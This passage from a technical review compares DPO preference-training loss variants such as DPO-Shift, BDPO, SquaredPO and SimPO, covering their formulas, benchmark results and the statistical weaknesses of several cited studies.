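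For label-only answers, the first effect usually reverses. When two labels hold nearly all the probability, raising one lowers the other, so their gradients point in opposite directions and pushing down the rejected label helps raise the correct one. For the soccer item with beta at 1 and neutral rejected, setting $f$ to 0.5 reduces the first step's rise in the logit of entailment from 0.5 to 0.32. In theory, such pairs need an $f$ above 1, but Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text on UltraFeedback when $f$ was 1.05.

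DPO-Shift clearly made chosen responses more probable than DPO did. On UltraFeedback's test data, their perplexity was 4.5 with $f$ at 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO, which corresponds to average token probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05. The evidence that DPO-Shift produced better answers is weaker. GPT-4o scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, under 16 settings of $f$. Seven settings beat DPO with Llama 3 8B, and three did with Qwen2 7B. In the other comparison, the judge model was given the dataset's reference answer and judged responses partly by their closeness to it, which favours a loss that keeps chosen responses probable.

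Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limit the rejected response's influence in another way. Their bounded loss, BDPO, replaces its probability under the trained model with a mixture of the trained and reference probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

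$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, so the model can't bring the loss to zero just by eliminating the rejected response. It also has to raise the probability of the chosen one. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair whose loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. At their preferred $\lambda$ of 0.5, it could still lose up to half of that probability.

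The first BDPO step is the same as a DPO-Shift step with $f$ equal to $\lambda$. The weight on the rejected response then shrinks as that response becomes less probable. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the weight is 0.09 once the rejected response has a tenth of its reference probability.

The bound should also reduce overconfidence on labels. In the earlier two-label example, 90% of similar items have the label A and the reference model gives both labels equal probability. With beta at 0.1, the BDPO loss is lowest when A has a probability of about 0.95, whereas the DPO loss is lowest when that probability is almost 1. This result follows from the formula, but Cho and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

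The tests measured how many answers were correct. Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on reasoning data for GSM8K and on UltraFeedback for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The reported IFEval score is the average of four accuracy measures.

| Loss | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 25.25 |
| DPO with NLL term | 26.91 | 25.95 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 26.46 |
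| BDPO | 29.95 | 27.15 |

The gain over DPO on GSM8K is 2.5 points, or about 33 of 1,319 problems. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs for each loss, so chance could explain much of the gain.

The NLL term didn't help on GSM8K in Cho and colleagues' experiments, although it added 11.3 points in those of Pang and colleagues. One possible reason is that Cho and colleagues' formula doesn't divide the term by the length of the response. If their code follows the formula, the term would have had far more weight than in the earlier experiments.

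### A different penalty for leaving the reference model

SquaredPO, introduced in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changes the KL penalty from which DPO starts. Let $\rho$ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its reference probability. The KL penalty averages $\rho \log \rho$ over responses drawn from the reference model, while SquaredPO's penalty averages $(\log \rho)^2/2$. The same steps as in DPO's derivation then lead to

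$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ell(y_w)}{\rho_w} - \frac{\ell(y_l)}{\rho_l}\right]\right)$$

The argument for the change is that a penalty counting only the responses in the dataset would produce the same DPO loss as one counting all responses. The function $\rho \log \rho$ is lowest at $\rho = 1/e$, so such a penalty is smallest when responses in the data fall to 37% of their reference probability. The new function is lowest at $\rho = 1$, where responses keep their reference probability. The paper proves that this property is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

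The earlier displacement example shows how much the losses differ. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and that of the wrong answer falls from 0.4 to 0.05. With beta at 1, every loss starts at 0.693.

| Loss | Value after the change |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.223 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ at 0.95 | 0.245 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ at 0.5 | 0.535 |
| BDPO, $\lambda$ at 0.5 | 0.754 |
| SquaredPO | below 0.000001 |

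Only BDPO's loss rises. SquaredPO's falls almost to zero, so its protection must come from how training proceeds. Dividing by $\rho$ acts like a higher beta for any response that has lost probability, which makes the training signal fade sooner. With beta at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, and the chosen response's probability unchanged, SquaredPO has practically stopped training on a pair once the rejected response has fallen to 1/400 of its reference probability, while DPO still has 97% of its initial training signal.

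The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%, so continued decline under DPO isn't always near-universal. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

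After one epoch of training, SquaredPO didn't score higher than DPO. MT-Bench scores were 7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.2% and 29.6%. A difference appeared only with longer training, in a test where GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
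| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining but barely improved on the original model. It used standard DPO settings, so tuning them might help.

The formula also has a drawback for classification, because the reward of a chosen response peaks when its probability is $e$ times the reference probability and then declines. If the correct label starts at a probability of 0.1, the chosen-response term of the loss stops raising that probability at 0.27. Beyond that, only the term that lowers the wrong label's probability can raise it further.

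### Twenty variants with five seeds each

In a controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, five times each with different random seeds. Li took the preference pairs from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems and measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems. Each variant kept its published default settings. The table shows nine of the twenty losses.

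| Loss | Main change from DPO | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | P against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | SFT loss added, no reference model | 53.89% | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | Penalty if the chosen response falls | 53.62% | 1.80 | 0.019 |
| IPO | Finite target margin | 52.36% | 0.75 | 0.061 |
| Conservative DPO | Soft labels | 50.72% | 1.89 | 0.49 |
| KTO | Single responses instead of pairs | 50.48% | 2.11 | 0.62 |
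| DPO | | 49.76% | 2.27 | |
| FocalPO | Less weight on wrongly ranked pairs | 47.04% | 3.27 | 0.17 |
| AlphaPO | Different reward, no reference model | 41.68% | 5.13 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | Average per token, no reference model | 38.23% | 2.12 | <0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. No gain met this threshold, and the only significant difference was a drop of 11.5 points with SimPO. SimPO's settings may explain part of that drop. With beta at 0.1 and a target of 0.5, training keeps pushing the two responses apart strongly until their average log-probabilities per token differ by 5, which is an average factor of about 150 in each token's probability.

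Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point. The data don't support so small a figure. Given the variation between seeds, ORPO's lead would have needed to exceed about 6 points to pass the corrected test. If a variant were 4 points better than DPO and both had a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison with five seeds each would detect the gain only about a quarter of the time, and reaching 80% would take about ten seeds each. Li states that the study has 80% power to detect a 1-point difference, but with that standard deviation its power would be about 1%.

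The seeding was also faulty, because a component that orders the training data did not use the seeds. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. It isn't clear why their accuracies still differed between runs, since identical training normally gives identical answers when the model always picks the most probable token.

Li fixed the fault and reran five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. This is some evidence that changing the loss can give a real gain of about 3 points on this task. SFT averaged 54.4% in the same reruns, 5.3 points above DPO and slightly above the best variant. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, so its advantage may come from better data. ORPO and DPO-Positive both discourage the probability of the chosen response from falling, and they may have done well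 because this brings training closer to SFT. Li doesn't report these probabilities, so it's unclear whether keeping them from falling raised accuracy.

### Rankings at other model sizes

Li also compared the main methods at four sizes. In the first four columns of results, an answer counts only if the model writes it in the expected format, while answers in other formats also count in the last column.

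| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters, while SFT fell from first or nearly first to last. Much of this reversal comes from the answer format. In the last column, DPO is first and SimPO is only 0.7 points above SFT. The low scores at 3 billion parameters have a similar cause. When any format counted, the untrained model scored 62.9%, and its score fell to between 40% and 45% after SFT, DPO or SimPO.

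At 7 billion parameters, DPO leads SFT in both columns, by 7.4 and 4.7 points, so SFT's advantage at 1.5 billion may not hold for larger models. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA and came before the seed fix, so each score effectively comes from one run. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA changed the scores by less than 2 points, which suggests that it didn't cause the reversal.

Changing the loss used in mathematics training had almost no effect on tasks outside the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, average scores on three multiple-choice tests differed by less than half a point between methods. Developers therefore can't expect to get a better classifier from mathematics training by changing the loss.

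### Closed questions after training on conversations

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks, several of which have a fixed set of answers. CPO drops the reference model and adds an NLL term. They trained Mistral 7B models on UltraFeedback, so the benchmarks measure how preference training on conversations affects other abilities. Some results for the instruction-tuned version follow.

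| Training | BoolQ | ARC | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.02 | 61.17 | 61.03 | 37.68 | 49.46 |
| DPO | 85.19 | 63.48 | 61.61 | 33.58 | 68.22 |
| IPO | 85.90 | 63.05 | 60.72 | 38.05 | 66.97 |
| KTO | 86.17 | 62.71 | 61.72 | 38.28 | 66.97 |
| CPO | 84.98 | 52.38 | 60.46 | 38.51 | 63.90 |

All five methods scored within 1.2 points of one another on BoolQ's yes/no questions. The three alternatives to DPO beat it by at least 4.5 points on GSM8K, but none beat it on ARC or TruthfulQA. Preference training seems to have helped greatly on TruthfulQA, but the SFT model was trained on a different set of conversations, so the data may account for part of the gap.

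The starting model also mattered. Saeidi and colleagues found that all four methods lowered the MMLU score of a Mistral model that had already gone through SFT, from 60.9 to between 59.1 and 59.9. Applied to the pretrained model instead, all four scored higher than SFT, at 62.3 to 63.1. They report one score per method and no measure of variation, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

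### A classifier that failed while chosen responses held steady

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) provides the clearest case of a modified loss that repaired probability without improving the classifier. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a DPO loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, plus an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. Most pairs ranked a detailed analysis above a shortened version without its figures and dates, and the rest ranked the right software tool above a wrong one.

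Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each, using eight seeds. The tasks were extracting three fields from a filing, writing a tool call, and assigning a query to one of five labels (the router). The earlier SFT stage had included router labels, but the preference data had none.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
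| Router | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

The chosen responses in the preference data kept almost the same probability throughout, as the SFT term should ensure. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the falling probability of the rejected responses. The average rejected token's probability fell by a factor of about a million. The SFT term didn't cover the correct router labels, and their per-token probability fell by about three quarters.

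Some router errors were invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, capitalised like the real ones. Answers outside the five valid labels peaked at 19.6% of all answers partway through training and fell to 10.6% by the end. Wrong choices among the valid labels kept rising and reached 25.8%, so restricting the model to those labels could bring accuracy back to 74.2% at most.

The lack of preference pairs for the router can't fully explain its decline, because extraction had none either and hardly changed. Yuan suggests that a bare label differs most from the long analyses that dominated the preference data, but three tasks are too few to test this. The study also had no run without the SFT term or with SFT alone, so it doesn't show which part of the loss caused the decline. For a model that both classifies and writes, the safest precaution is to include classification items in the preference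 training and test the labels several times during training, since the router had already lost 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 steps.
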